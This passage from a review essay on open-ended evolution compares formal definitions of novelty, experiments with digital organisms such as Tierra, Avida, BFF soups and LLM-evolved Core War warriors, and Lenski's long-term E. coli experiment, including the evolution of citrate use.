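Novelty requires change, but a population that cycles among old types changes without producing anything new. Complexity and diversity can rise indefinitely only if novelty continues. Dolson and colleagues regard major transitions as a fifth hallmark of open-ended evolution, besides these four, but had no measure for them.

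MODES replaces the shadow run with a filter. An organism counts only if it still has living descendants a set number of generations later, which removes the many mutants that quickly die out. The filter is much easier to apply than a shadow run, which requires the researcher to find and randomise every event in which selection acts. But it also counts some lineages that survive by luck.

Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on Avida and on a standard family of artificial fitness landscapes, and the results agreed with what they already knew about both. The measures cannot be used to prove that novelty is unbounded, and it is not useful to describe the change measure as bounded or unbounded. They are better suited to comparisons, such as testing whether novelty or complexity increases when a researcher enlarges a medium and changes nothing else.

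### Exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty

Taylor distinguishes a longer leg from the first wing, which counts of new components do not do, by asking what an observer would have to change in a description of the system. The description has two layers: a model of the organisms and their interactions, and a meta-model, the set of concepts used to build such models.

- Exploratory novelty fits the existing model. A simulated creature with limbs of a new length is an example.
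- Expansive novelty requires a new model but no new concepts. If every creature so far has slithered, the first one to walk is a new case of moving forward over the ground.
- Transformational novelty requires a new concept, such as flight in a world where everything has moved on the ground.

Taylor considers a system open-ended with respect to a kind of novelty if it keeps producing adaptive examples of that kind. He judges each novelty against the observer's initial description. Banzhaf and his co-authors update the description as they go, so for them only the first major transition counts as transformational.

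A fixed medium can support exploratory novelty until its stock of viable forms runs out, and it can also support the other two kinds. The laws of physics and chemistry did not change when organisms evolved sight. Sight had always been possible, but a description of earlier life would not have included it. Taylor attributes this kind of novelty to parts that do new things in combination. Joining batteries end to end only raises the voltage, whereas joining amino acids in the right order can produce a protein that responds to light, without requiring any new kinds of amino acid.

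A medium's fixed rules therefore matter less than how much organisms can do with them that nobody has yet described. Barricelli's Tac Tix strategies, for example, allowed only exploratory novelty. A richer simulation might surprise even the programmer who wrote all its rules, because she can know the rules without having a concept for everything that can be built with them.

Taylor also concludes that the usual evolutionary mechanisms, including coevolution and changes in how mutation works, directly explain only exploratory open-endedness. The other kinds depend on the building blocks and laws of the medium. This is a good argument for treating the medium as a separate requirement. However, the classification depends on the starting description, because an observer who begins with fewer concepts will count more novelties as transformational.

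### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build the observer into the definition. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which may be designs, scientific papers or successive versions of an AI agent. An observer who has seen the first t artefacts tries to predict artefact number T. The error is ℓ(t, T), and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its expected value, averaged over any randomness in the artefacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

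- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that whenever an observer stops learning, some later artefact will be harder to predict. The second means that seeing more of the history always improves the prediction. Both hold if the error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts is T − t. After 10 artefacts, the error is 10 for the 20th and 20 for the 30th, so later artefacts are harder to predict. Seeing five more artefacts reduces the error for the 20th to 5.

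Random noise does not qualify as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television showing uniform static. The observer first learns that every pattern is equally likely. From then on, the expected error is the same for every future frame, so novelty ends. If someone keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrarily chosen kind of noise, the observer may be surprised each time but cannot use the earlier kinds to predict the next, so the sequence is not learnable.

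A fixed syllabus fails in a different way. Someone reading a saved copy of Wikipedia in a sensible order will meet harder articles, and the earlier ones will help. If the articles cover a narrow subject, the reader eventually understands them all and nothing new is left. If they cover a broad one, the reader's memory fills up first. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, so a longer reading history no longer helps.

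Hughes and colleagues therefore allow that a system can be open-ended for a limited period. Their example is AdA, an AI agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month, which they attribute to limits in both the task space and the agent's neural network.

Observers can refute learnability by finding a case where more history did not help, but they can neither confirm nor refute novelty from a finite record, because a more surprising artefact might always come later. If the output involves no randomness and the set of possible artefacts is finite, novelty must eventually fail, because any one prediction can be wrong by only a finite number of different amounts, and no error can exceed the largest. Novelty can also hold for ever with very little happening. For example, an error of 1 − 1/(1 + T − t) satisfies both inequalities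 but never reaches 1.

### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues define artificial superhuman intelligence as AI that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that people and societies gain new knowledge by open-ended invention, so an AI that surpasses people must be capable of it too. A model trained once on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset. They expected progress from larger datasets alone to level off soon, and proposed adding methods that let a model generate its own tasks, test its ideas and learn from the results.

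The step from "superhuman" to "open-ended" is questionable, because a system could outperform everyone at every existing task and then never improve again. It would meet the definition of superhuman intelligence without producing endless novelty. Hughes and colleagues similarly note that an algorithm built to create an AI that passes the Turing test need not produce anything new once it has succeeded. The argument works better if the tasks include making discoveries indefinitely, but then open-endedness is part of the premise.

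Another difficulty is that open-endedness depends on the observer. If a superhuman system's work became too advanced for people to learn from, the system would no longer be open-ended for them, but it would still be superhuman. Open-endedness for human observers is therefore essential, at most, to superhuman AI that people can understand and use.

The learnability condition is also very demanding. A single paper that did not help a student predict the next one would disqualify a research field, so human science would probably fail. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which extra history only rarely makes prediction worse. They also acknowledge that developers retrain models on new data and that a model's output depends on its context. Their objection to fixed datasets therefore barely applies to agents whose memory, code or weights keep changing.

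### A system that emits random strings

The definitions differ most clearly on a program that prints a new random 1,000-bit string at every step. The evolutionary measures can apply to it if each string is treated as an individual that lives for a random time and leaves no offspring.

| Definition or measure | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Possible types far outnumber individuals | Open-ended | About 10^301 strings are possible |
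| Something new keeps appearing | Open-ended in practice | Repeats are extremely unlikely |
| Evolutionary activity statistics | No adaptive activity | Random survival gives the same result |
| MODES | No novelty | No string has descendants, so none passes the filter |
| Exploratory, expansive or transformational | Not open-ended | The strings are not adaptive |
| Novelty and learnability | Not open-ended | The expected error never rises, and history does not reduce it |

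Echo came close to this case when Bedau and colleagues raised its mutation rate to nearly 1. Almost every offspring had a new genotype and diversity was very high, but the simulation behaved just like its shadow, so they classed it as having no adaptive activity.

If the strings grow longer, so that the string at step T has T bits, and the observer measures error in bits, then later strings are always harder to predict and the system meets the novelty condition. But earlier strings still don't help the observer predict later ones, so the system fails only the learnability condition.

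### Human observers and weaker models

Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues discuss DeepMind's Go programs, with the successive versions produced in training as the artefacts. Expert players found the moves surprising and improved by studying them, so for experts the sequence was open-ended. Average players eventually can no longer learn from such an unusual style. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would never find anything new.

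A human observer can therefore judge that a population is not open-ended either because it has stopped producing anything the observer cannot predict or because it has moved beyond what the observer can learn. The second possibility matters for safety, because people who cannot learn from a system's output cannot give it informed oversight. An AI system with a larger memory might also judge itself open-ended long after people have stopped doing so, which is one reason Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers.

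They also suggest using language models as judges. A judge weaker than the population it observes could rate as novel what a better observer would have predicted, or dismiss as noise patterns that a better observer could have learned. Comparing several judges would help somewhat. If a stronger model keeps improving its predictions after a weaker one has stalled, the weaker one is missing patterns that can be learned. If neither improves, the output may be random or too complex for either to learn.

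Hughes and colleagues answer the charge of subjectivity by saying that the claim can be measured once the observer is fixed. They add that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if "reasonable" means approximating Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. No computer can carry out that method exactly, and eventual agreement is of little use to someone who has to judge a population now.

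A judge also stops being independent if its verdicts help decide what the system produces next. Hughes and colleagues call such a judge a proxy observer. Selection would then favour whatever the judge rates as novel, and a population could get steadily better at getting high novelty ratings from one particular model without producing anything that people would recognise as new.

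## Experiments with digital organisms

Researchers who build digital organisms write the rules of the medium themselves, so they can count how many programs those rules allow. Most of their systems allow far more programs than could appear in any run, which makes them a good test of whether a large medium is enough for unbounded novelty.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra hoping to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. He skipped the origin of life and began with a program that could already reproduce. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the medium as a block of memory on a simulated computer, with room for 60,000 instructions. A program reproduces by running its own code. It finds its beginning and end, reserves a free block of the right size, copies itself there one instruction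 at a time and releases the copy. When memory is about 80% full, the system starts removing programs, mostly the oldest, though programs that make errors tend to be removed sooner. Bits flip at random, in memory and during copying, so any instruction can change.

Ray knew that a large space of programs would be useless if almost every mutation were fatal, as it is in ordinary machine code. He therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions, a number comparable to the genetic code's 20 amino acids and 64 codons. By contrast, he counted about 10^11 different instructions in some versions of Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, when he included their numeric operands. He also let Tierra's programs find places in memory by searching for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address.

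Each run began with one hand-written program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long. Its descendants soon filled the memory, and parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. A single flipped bit could produce one by changing the pattern that marked the start of the ancestor's copying routine into the pattern that marked the ancestor's end. The mutant then measured itself as 45 instructions long and had offspring that lacked the copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could find and run a neighbour's copying routine.

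Some programs of 79 instructions then resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. Hyper-parasites appeared next. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and reset it to copy the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. The surviving programs were close relatives, and some evolved to reproduce only in groups, but cheaters later invaded these groups.

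Ray described these results as open-ended evolution. They are still impressive for the descendants of one 80-instruction program, but the novelty did not last. According to Maley, the first parasites used something that no program had used before, but most later innovations drove earlier types extinct, so the population turned over without becoming much more diverse. Russell Standish later measured the information in Tierran programs and found no growth in complexity. Taylor notes that the innovations were either ecological tricks, such as parasitism, or optimisations, such as shorter code, and blames the limited ways programs could affect one another.

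### What write protection bought and what it cost

That limit was partly deliberate. Ray compared Tierra's write protection to a cell membrane, because programs without it tend to wreck each other. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers introduced a working replicator by hand into Coreworld, an earlier system without such protection. The replicator failed to take over, and copying errors eventually drove it extinct.

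Taylor regards write protection as the decision that made prolonged evolution possible in Tierra and Avida, while isolating programs from each other. In Tierra, Ray still let programs read and run each other's instructions, which all the parasites and hyper-parasites depended on. Avida restricted this access further by giving each program a private address space. Taylor adds that isolation weakens the drive for further evolution, because organisms that have little effect on each other create little pressure to adapt.

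### Avida's logic functions

Avida's designers added an external reward for performing certain computations. The programs live on a grid, descend from a hand-written ancestor and copy themselves. Each receives processor time in proportion to a score for the computations it performs, so a program that performs a rewarded computation runs faster and reproduces sooner. The programs' code can vary freely, but the experimenters fix the list of rewarded computations.

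In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues used this set-up to study how a complex ability could evolve. They rewarded nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they are equal, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only that function, it evolved in none of 50. The programming language and the set of possible programs were the same in both cases, but in the second, selection did not preserve the simpler abilities from which the complex one could be assembled.

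This is good evidence that pathways matter, and Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, call it a landmark study. But it was unlikely to show open-ended evolution, because only nine functions were rewarded. Once a population can perform all nine, it can still find faster or shorter ways to do so, but it gets no reward for a tenth.

### Geb and the claim of unbounded activity

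Geb has the best formal claim to open-endedness of any of these systems. When Soros and Stanley wrote, it was the only artificial system that had passed the evolutionary activity test. Geb is a two-dimensional world whose edges join up, inhabited by organisms with evolving neural networks. The networks can grow and change, and they control a fixed set of actions such as moving, turning, mating and fighting. Organisms are not selected for reproduction by an outside score.

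They doubted that passing the test settled much. Other researchers dispute its assumption that whatever lasts is beneficial. A steady supply of adaptations also need not lead to an explosion of complexity. Maley's much simpler parasite model passed a relaxed version of the test too, which makes passing less impressive.

Channon's later scaling experiments are better evidence on whether unbounded novelty needs an unlimited medium. He raised two limits: the size of the world, which caps the population, and the maximum number of neurons in each organism. When he raised only one, the complexity of the most complex organism levelled off. When he raised both, it kept increasing as far as he could test, in runs that sometimes took years. The increase was only logarithmic, so each further gain in complexity needed a world several times larger.

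The room available to each organism limited evolution in Geb, but Channon could see this only when he also enlarged the population. He found that the networks became more elaborate, though extremely slowly, and that this growth did not involve new kinds of senses or actions.

### Chromaria and the removal of one condition

Soros and Stanley proposed to find out what open-ended evolution needs by building a world that has all the suspected ingredients and removing them one at a time. They listed four conditions:

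- An individual must meet some non-trivial minimal criterion before it can reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
- The potential size and complexity of individuals must be unbounded in principle.

The last condition is close to Taylor's requirement for the medium, but it covers only individuals. The second condition is about what individuals make possible for one another.

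Chromaria is a simulated world of coloured creatures on a coloured plane. Each creature starts at the centre, travels and gets one attempt to plant itself. It succeeds if its colours roughly match those it senses around it, and only successful planters reproduce. At first the only suitable places are in the coloured border. A planted creature stays where it is and becomes part of the environment, so a creature of a new colour creates a place where others of that colour can plant. Evolution can change both the body and a neural controller with up to 30,448 connections. There are no predators, and creatures do not compete to reproduce, since every successful planter gets to reproduce.

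In the control runs, Soros and Stanley made the creatures unable to sense each other but kept everything else the same, including the set of possible bodies and controllers. They ran each version ten times, five from each of two starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions. The population spread across the world and diversified in colour in the normal runs, but stayed near its starting state in the control runs. The average variance in the creatures' paths was 1,273 in the normal runs against 380 in the control runs in one world, and 1,579 against 625 in the other.

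This is one of the cleanest comparisons available, because the range of possible individuals was identical and only their influence on each other changed. But the measure is weak, because creatures that can plant in more places will naturally take more varied paths, whether or not they are doing anything new in a deeper sense. Also, 50,000 reproductions are too few to tell whether the normal runs would have settled later.

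The 2014 experiment removed only the second condition, so it provides no evidence about the fourth. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) later varied the first condition. They contrast the orderly divergence they were looking for with what happens when the criterion is extremely strict or completely relaxed.

### Replicators that arise from random code

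The systems described so far all begin with organisms that can already reproduce, or with a world that reproduces them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead started with random bytes. Their usual "soup" holds 131,072 (2^17) programs of 64 bytes each, written in a very small language called BFF. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which can overwrite the program that contains them. In each round, or epoch, the system joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single 128-byte program, and splits it again. The system does not reward copying or protect any program from being overwritten.

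At first the programs only scrambled each other, but in 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected takeovers by checking how well the soup compressed, since many copies of one program take up little space in a compressed file. Takeovers were about as common without background mutation as with it, and only three in 1,000 runs had one within the first 128 epochs. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

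Some of the same researchers have since revised that explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that detects a replicator as soon as it appears, so they could separate its origin from its spread. A BFF soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million program tests on average. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million tests, but drawing half of the bytes from the language's instructions and half from the other values took only 450,000. Counting one especially useful number among the instructions reduced this to 94,000.

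Mutating existing programs a few bytes at a time gave similar results, provided that the mutations favoured useful bytes. With uniformly random mutations at a comparable rate, the search took hundreds of millions of tests, far longer than the soup took. Interaction is therefore one way to find a replicator, but well-chosen mutations are a better one. A replicator can still take over the soup only if programs interact.

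Whether replicators took over depended heavily on the programming language. In a variant of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over within 1,000 epochs in nearly every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, they never did in billions of executions. SUBLEQ can express any computation, including replicators, but random changes practically never produced them. The shortest one the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long, and even a modified version of the language needed 25. When they inserted a replicator into SUBLEQ by hand, its copies quickly and often took over.

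Evolution continued for a while after the first takeover. On a grid of 16-byte programs for the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor, several waves of replicators replaced one another. Early ones copied themselves a couple of bytes at a time, and later ones used an instruction that copies a whole block. In Forth, slightly different replicators were still competing after 20,000 steps. Almost all the novelty was in better ways to copy. In one long-running version of the Forth system, the replicators kept changing but stayed broadly alike.

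### Random programs that also had to solve problems

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (July 2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues let replicators gain an advantage by evaluating polynomials as well as by copying themselves. They filled 32 separate grids, or niches, with a total of 2^19 (524,288) random 32-byte Z80 programs. Each niche had its own polynomial for programs to evaluate, such as n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so all but the simplest polynomials require a loop.

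Before pairing a program with another, the system runs it alone on three input values. If all three answers are correct, the chance that the pairing goes ahead rises from 0.3 to as much as 1, minus a small penalty for slow programs. The system then joins the pair and runs it, as in the earlier soups. Correct answers do not cause a program to be copied, so one that solves its polynomial but cannot copy itself will eventually be overwritten by one that can.

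Over a million epochs, replication and arithmetic reliably evolved together, but the first replicators left no room for arithmetic. They were chains of instructions that pushed two bytes at a time into the neighbouring program, and a working chain filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved polynomials fell. Replicators that used the block-copy instruction then took over. They tolerated mutations better and needed only about four bytes, which left the rest of the program free for other uses.

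The change also happened without the polynomials, but more slowly. Cicala and colleagues disabled the block-copy instruction and all its close relatives except one, which moves a single byte. A replicator then evolved that used that instruction in a loop. It consistently took over when there were polynomials to solve, but without them it had not finished taking over after ten million epochs. The pressure to solve polynomials had therefore sped up the evolution of copying.

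Programs needed contact between niches to solve the harder polynomials. Normally, 5% of pairings could involve a partner from anywhere in the population, so a program that had solved an easy polynomial could land in a niche with a harder one. Niches solved only linear polynomials without this contact, but did worse on the harder ones if there was too much of it. The researchers also tested isolated populations of 524,288 programs, 32 times the size of a niche, on one polynomial each. These populations solved at most 15 of the easiest polynomials, and partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. A much larger population did not make up for the lack of intermediate problems, which is consistent with the result from Avida.

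Another control replaced evolved copying with exact copying by the system. Populations then solved more of the hard polynomials, presumably because every byte was available for arithmetic and no mutation could destroy the ability to reproduce. Taylor partly anticipated this in *Creativity in Evolution*, arguing that a good starting organism should leave most of the copying to its environment, since mutations can break a copying procedure it carries itself. However, the populations that evolved their own copying reached the same solutions by more varied routes, even when the researchers raised the mutation rate in the control.

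Cicala and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the 32-byte limit and to programs' inability to cooperate on a problem. The limit clearly mattered early on, when the first replicators took up all 32 bytes. But it cannot be the only cause, because programs in a version with 64 niches evolved to evaluate polynomials up to the sixth degree. The additional problems raised the ceiling by providing more intermediate steps. In both versions the researchers chose the problems, so a population that solved them all would have nothing left to gain except speed and more robust copying.

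### Digital Red Queen

Random changes to a program often fail, which has long been an obstacle in these experiments. Language models can propose changes that are much more likely to work. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used one to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and each tries to make the others crash. None of the memory is write-protected, and a warrior can overwrite its opponents, copy itself, search for enemies or modify its own code while running.

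The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms must keep evolving just to keep up with others that are also evolving. The method starts with one warrior. In each round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) repeatedly writes and edits candidates, and the program keeps those that do best against the champions of earlier rounds. To preserve variety, it stores the best candidate for each combination of how much memory a warrior touches and how many parallel processes it starts. The winner joins the list of opponents for the next round.

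A single round produced specialists. The researchers evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 283 of these opponents, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 28%. Over many rounds, in 96 separate runs, warriors got better against human-written opponents they had never met. Playing against a longer list of past champions, rather than only the latest one, reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) by 77%.

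Runs that started from different warriors also converged in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues measure by a warrior's scores against 317 human-written opponents. Within each run, behaviour changed less and less from round to round. The source code did not converge, so different runs produced similar behaviour with different programs. The researchers compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

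Convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. If the fitted curve held, complete convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds. Some of the convergence may come from the method. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that each new champion is a smaller part of a growing list of opponents, so the pressure on the next warrior changes less each round. Scores also have a maximum, and warriors that approach it will look more alike even if they win in different ways.

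Even so, this result is some evidence against the idea that an arms race in a rich medium will keep producing novelty. Core War can in principle run any computation, the language model supplied workable mutations, and the opponents kept changing, but behaviour still drifted towards one general-purpose style. However, the goal of the game never changed, and warriors had no part in making the next generation, since the language model wrote them and an outside program selected them.

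### Vast media that settled anyway

None of these populations came close to running out of possible programs. The table compares the number of possible programs of a typical length with an estimate of how many a run could have tried. The estimate is generous because it assumes that every program was new at every epoch or birth.

| System | Possible programs | Tried in one run, at most |
|---|---|---|
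| Tierra, 80 instructions | 10^120 | about 10^5 in the first 100 million executed instructions |
| BFF, 64 bytes | 10^154 | about 2 × 10^9 in 16,000 epochs |
| Z80 with polynomials, 32 bytes | 10^77 | about 5 × 10^11 in a million epochs |

A shortage of possible individuals did not stop the BFF populations, even if only viable programs are counted. Knierim and colleagues found one replicator in about 29 million random programs, which implies more than 10^146 replicators of that length. Nearly all of them are presumably a short copying loop surrounded by bytes that do nothing, so there are far fewer kinds of replicator.

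Experiments that changed one factor at a time also suggest that the size of the medium is not all that matters. Lenski and colleagues changed the rewards but kept the language, Soros and Stanley changed what creatures could sense but kept the range of possible creatures, and Cicala and colleagues changed the contact between niches. Each change made a large difference to what evolved, although the size of the medium stayed constant. In Channon's scaling tests and the replicators that filled all 32 bytes, however, the room inside each individual was a real constraint. Both sets of results are compatible with Taylor's view that a large medium is necessary, but they give no reason to think that it is enough.

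### Whether the interactions were too narrow

Taylor's requirement can be defended against this evidence because it is for a practically unlimited diversity of both individuals and interactions, and these media arguably supplied only the first. A Tierran program can run its neighbour's code but not alter it. Avida's programs mostly affect each other by competing for space. Creatures in Geb choose from a few built-in actions, and those in Chromaria can only provide a coloured background for one another. Even if such a world allows a very large number of programs, most of the differences between them don't affect other organisms.

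Some evidence supports this. The liveliest period in Tierra came from the one form of contact Ray had left open, and blocking contact in Chromaria stopped diversification. In Horiguchi and Sayama's experiments with Hash Chemistry, the rules of competition strongly affected how much of an enormous space evolution explored. In the Z80 study, some programs came to use a leftover difference in one register to detect whether they were being tested, which is a small example of the kind of side effect Taylor hoped for.

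Removing write protection does not seem to be enough, though. Programs in BFF, the Z80 soups and Core War can overwrite each other freely, and they still settled on a few ways of copying or fighting. A defender of the requirement can answer that overwriting bytes is only one kind of interaction, however many bytes there are. That may be right, but unless someone specifies beforehand how to count kinds of interaction, a defender can claim that almost any population that stalls had too few.

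Chromaria comes closest to a test, but its result is ambiguous. When the creatures could no longer sense each other, they lost both a form of interaction and the changing surroundings that kept altering selection. The result could be evidence that novelty needs a richer medium or that it needs continual environmental change. Separating the two would take an experiment that widens the range of interactions while holding the rate of environmental change constant, or one that raises that rate while holding the range of interactions constant.

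## Evidence from bacteria and the fossil record

Life on Earth is the only system that researchers widely accept as open-ended. Its medium is physical chemistry, which allows an enormous number of different molecules and the kind of side effects that Taylor found missing from most simulations. But chemistry alone does not guarantee novelty, since the RNA strands that stopped evolving at about 200 bases had the same chemistry. Better evidence comes from bacteria that researchers have followed for decades and from the fossil record.

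### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida study of logic functions, founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Each lives in a flask of broth with a little glucose as food. Every day, a researcher moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive. The experiment has passed 75,000 generations, according to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*.

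Lenski deliberately kept the conditions simple. The broth and temperature stay the same, and the low glucose level keeps the bacteria sparse, so they affect one another less through their waste products. If adaptation depends on a changing environment, these populations should have reached a fitness peak and stopped adapting.

To measure fitness, the researchers mix an evolved population with its thawed ancestor and let the two compete. Fitness, w, is the evolved population's growth rate divided by the ancestor's. A fitness of 1.5 means the evolved bacteria double 15 times while the ancestor doubles 10 times.

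### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations of fitness data. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fits, where t is the number of generations:

- Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)
- Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

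Both curves rise more and more slowly. In the hyperbola, t/(t + 4431) approaches 1, so fitness can never exceed 1.7007. The power law has no ceiling and passes that value after about 52,000 generations. It reaches a fitness of 2 after about 286,000 generations, which would take more than a century of daily transfers, and a fitness of 3 after about 20 million generations.

Both curves fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better. The power law also accurately predicted later gains when Wiser and colleagues fitted the curves to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, whereas the hyperbola consistently underestimated them.

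Lenski and colleagues then tested the curves on another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the twelve populations, using a rival from generation 40,000 to keep the differences in fitness small, since small differences are easier to measure precisely.

| Generations | Observed gain | Power-law prediction | Hyperbola prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
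| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The estimated fitness of all nine populations rose in both intervals. The hyperbola predicted far too little improvement. The power law also predicted slightly too little over the whole period, though the difference was only marginally significant. These results are strong evidence against a ceiling of 1.7, but they cannot rule out a higher one. A curve that has followed the power law so far but later levels off near 3 would fit just as well.

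The upward trend does not depend on one way of calculating fitness. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) showed that fitness per generation can in principle keep rising after fitness per daily cycle has levelled off. When they recalculated the results of Lenski's experiment, both measures gave the same long-term trend, although they ranked the populations differently at almost every time point.

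*The stagnation paradox* points out, however, that although the evolved populations have higher fitness in these competitions, they produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone.

### What the mutations add

Wiser and colleagues derived the power law from a model with two main features. Lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, so some of these mutations are lost, and each new mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit. The model correctly predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster.

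But other models can produce much the same curve. *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (2016) derives a similar power law without competition between beneficial mutations. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish between models, including some in which mutations do not interact directly. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about why fitness keeps improving or how much further it can improve.

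Genome sequencing showed that beneficial mutations often appeared in the same genes in most or all populations, but very few were identical in DNA sequence. Different genotypes may therefore have functioned in much the same way, which is another reason not to measure novelty by counting genotypes.

One population, Ara+1, had the lowest fitness of the nine and the smallest gain between generations 40,000 and 60,000. If mutations help less in fitter bacteria, it should have been catching up with the others. It had accumulated many mutations caused by a mobile piece of DNA that inserts itself into genes. Lenski and colleagues suggest that these insertions may have left it with fewer or smaller improvements within reach. They have not demonstrated this, but if they are right, a population can run short of ways to improve even when its medium is physical chemistry.

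### The population that learned to use citrate

The broth also contains citrate, another possible food, with about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule, but the ancestral strain cannot use citrate when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the citrate to a 1950 recipe, in which it made penicillin more effective at killing unwanted bacteria. Later laboratories kept the recipe for other purposes.

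After about 31,500 generations, bacteria in one population began to use citrate. A mutation had duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed a copy of *citT*, the gene for a citrate transporter, beside a promoter (a sequence that switches a gene on) that works when oxygen is present. The transporter brought citrate into the cell but exported other useful compounds, such as succinate, in exchange. At first the bacteria could use only a little citrate. A further mutation switched on a second transporter, which brought the succinate back. By generation 33,000, bacteria that could use all the citrate had taken over, and they later diversified.

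*E. coli* already had the genes for both transporters, and evolution changed when those genes were active. This is a good example of what Taylor meant by existing parts becoming useful in a new way.

In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported reviving bacteria from different points in this population's history and letting them evolve again. Citrate use rarely reappeared. It did so more often in bacteria from later generations, and never in bacteria from before generation 20,000. If the *citT* mutation had been equally likely to succeed at any time, the earlier bacteria should have evolved citrate use just as often. The results suggested that at least two earlier genetic changes had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

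Leon and colleagues tested how adding an activated copy of *citT* affected the fitness of bacteria from different generations. It raised fitness by 2.4% in the genetic background where citrate use evolved and by about 1% in the original ancestor, although the evidence for the 1% effect was weak. It was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains, and reduced fitness by more than 20% in five of those 11.

So the first step toward citrate use was probably available from the start, but bacteria with other mutations that offered larger gains on glucose would have outcompeted the early citrate users. Some lineages then acquired mutations that made the step harmful. Citrate use, which gave access to a much larger food supply, became likely to evolve only after further mutations had made the step beneficial again and competition over glucose had slowed.

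*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) disputes that the innovation depended on rare earlier mutations. Minnich and Hovde used *E. coli* K12, a strain that needs one fewer mutation because it can already switch on the second transporter. When citrate was the only food, K12 evolved to use it within 12 to 100 generations. It also did so in glucose broth after one or two transfers, if they transferred it weekly instead of daily.

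Minnich and Hovde estimate that the probability of getting both mutations Lenski's strain needed was about 1 in 10^14, and that about 10^14 cells had lived by generation 33,000, so we would expect about one success by chance. But their calculation assumes the two mutations had to occur together, whereas in the flask the second arose among descendants of a cell that already had the first. It also does not explain why later samples did better than earlier ones under the same conditions.

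Their figures help to show where the difficulty lay. At the rate they give for single-letter changes in DNA, each such change would have arisen at least 10,000 times among 10^14 cells. Nearly every single-letter change had therefore occurred many times, but only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of changes had occurred at all. How often a useful sequence arose depended on which intermediate changes selection preserved.

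### Getting fitter without becoming something new

Wiser and colleagues dropped one population from the fitness curve once it had evolved the ability to use citrate, because the standard competitions were no longer a suitable measure of its fitness. The evidence that fitness can rise without limit therefore does not include the experiment's most striking innovation.

The nine populations in the later test kept getting fitter while still living on glucose, so their gains could all have been refinements of the same way of life. Novelty can also begin with very little gain in fitness. The first step towards using citrate raised fitness by only one or two per cent, too little to stand out on a fitness curve.

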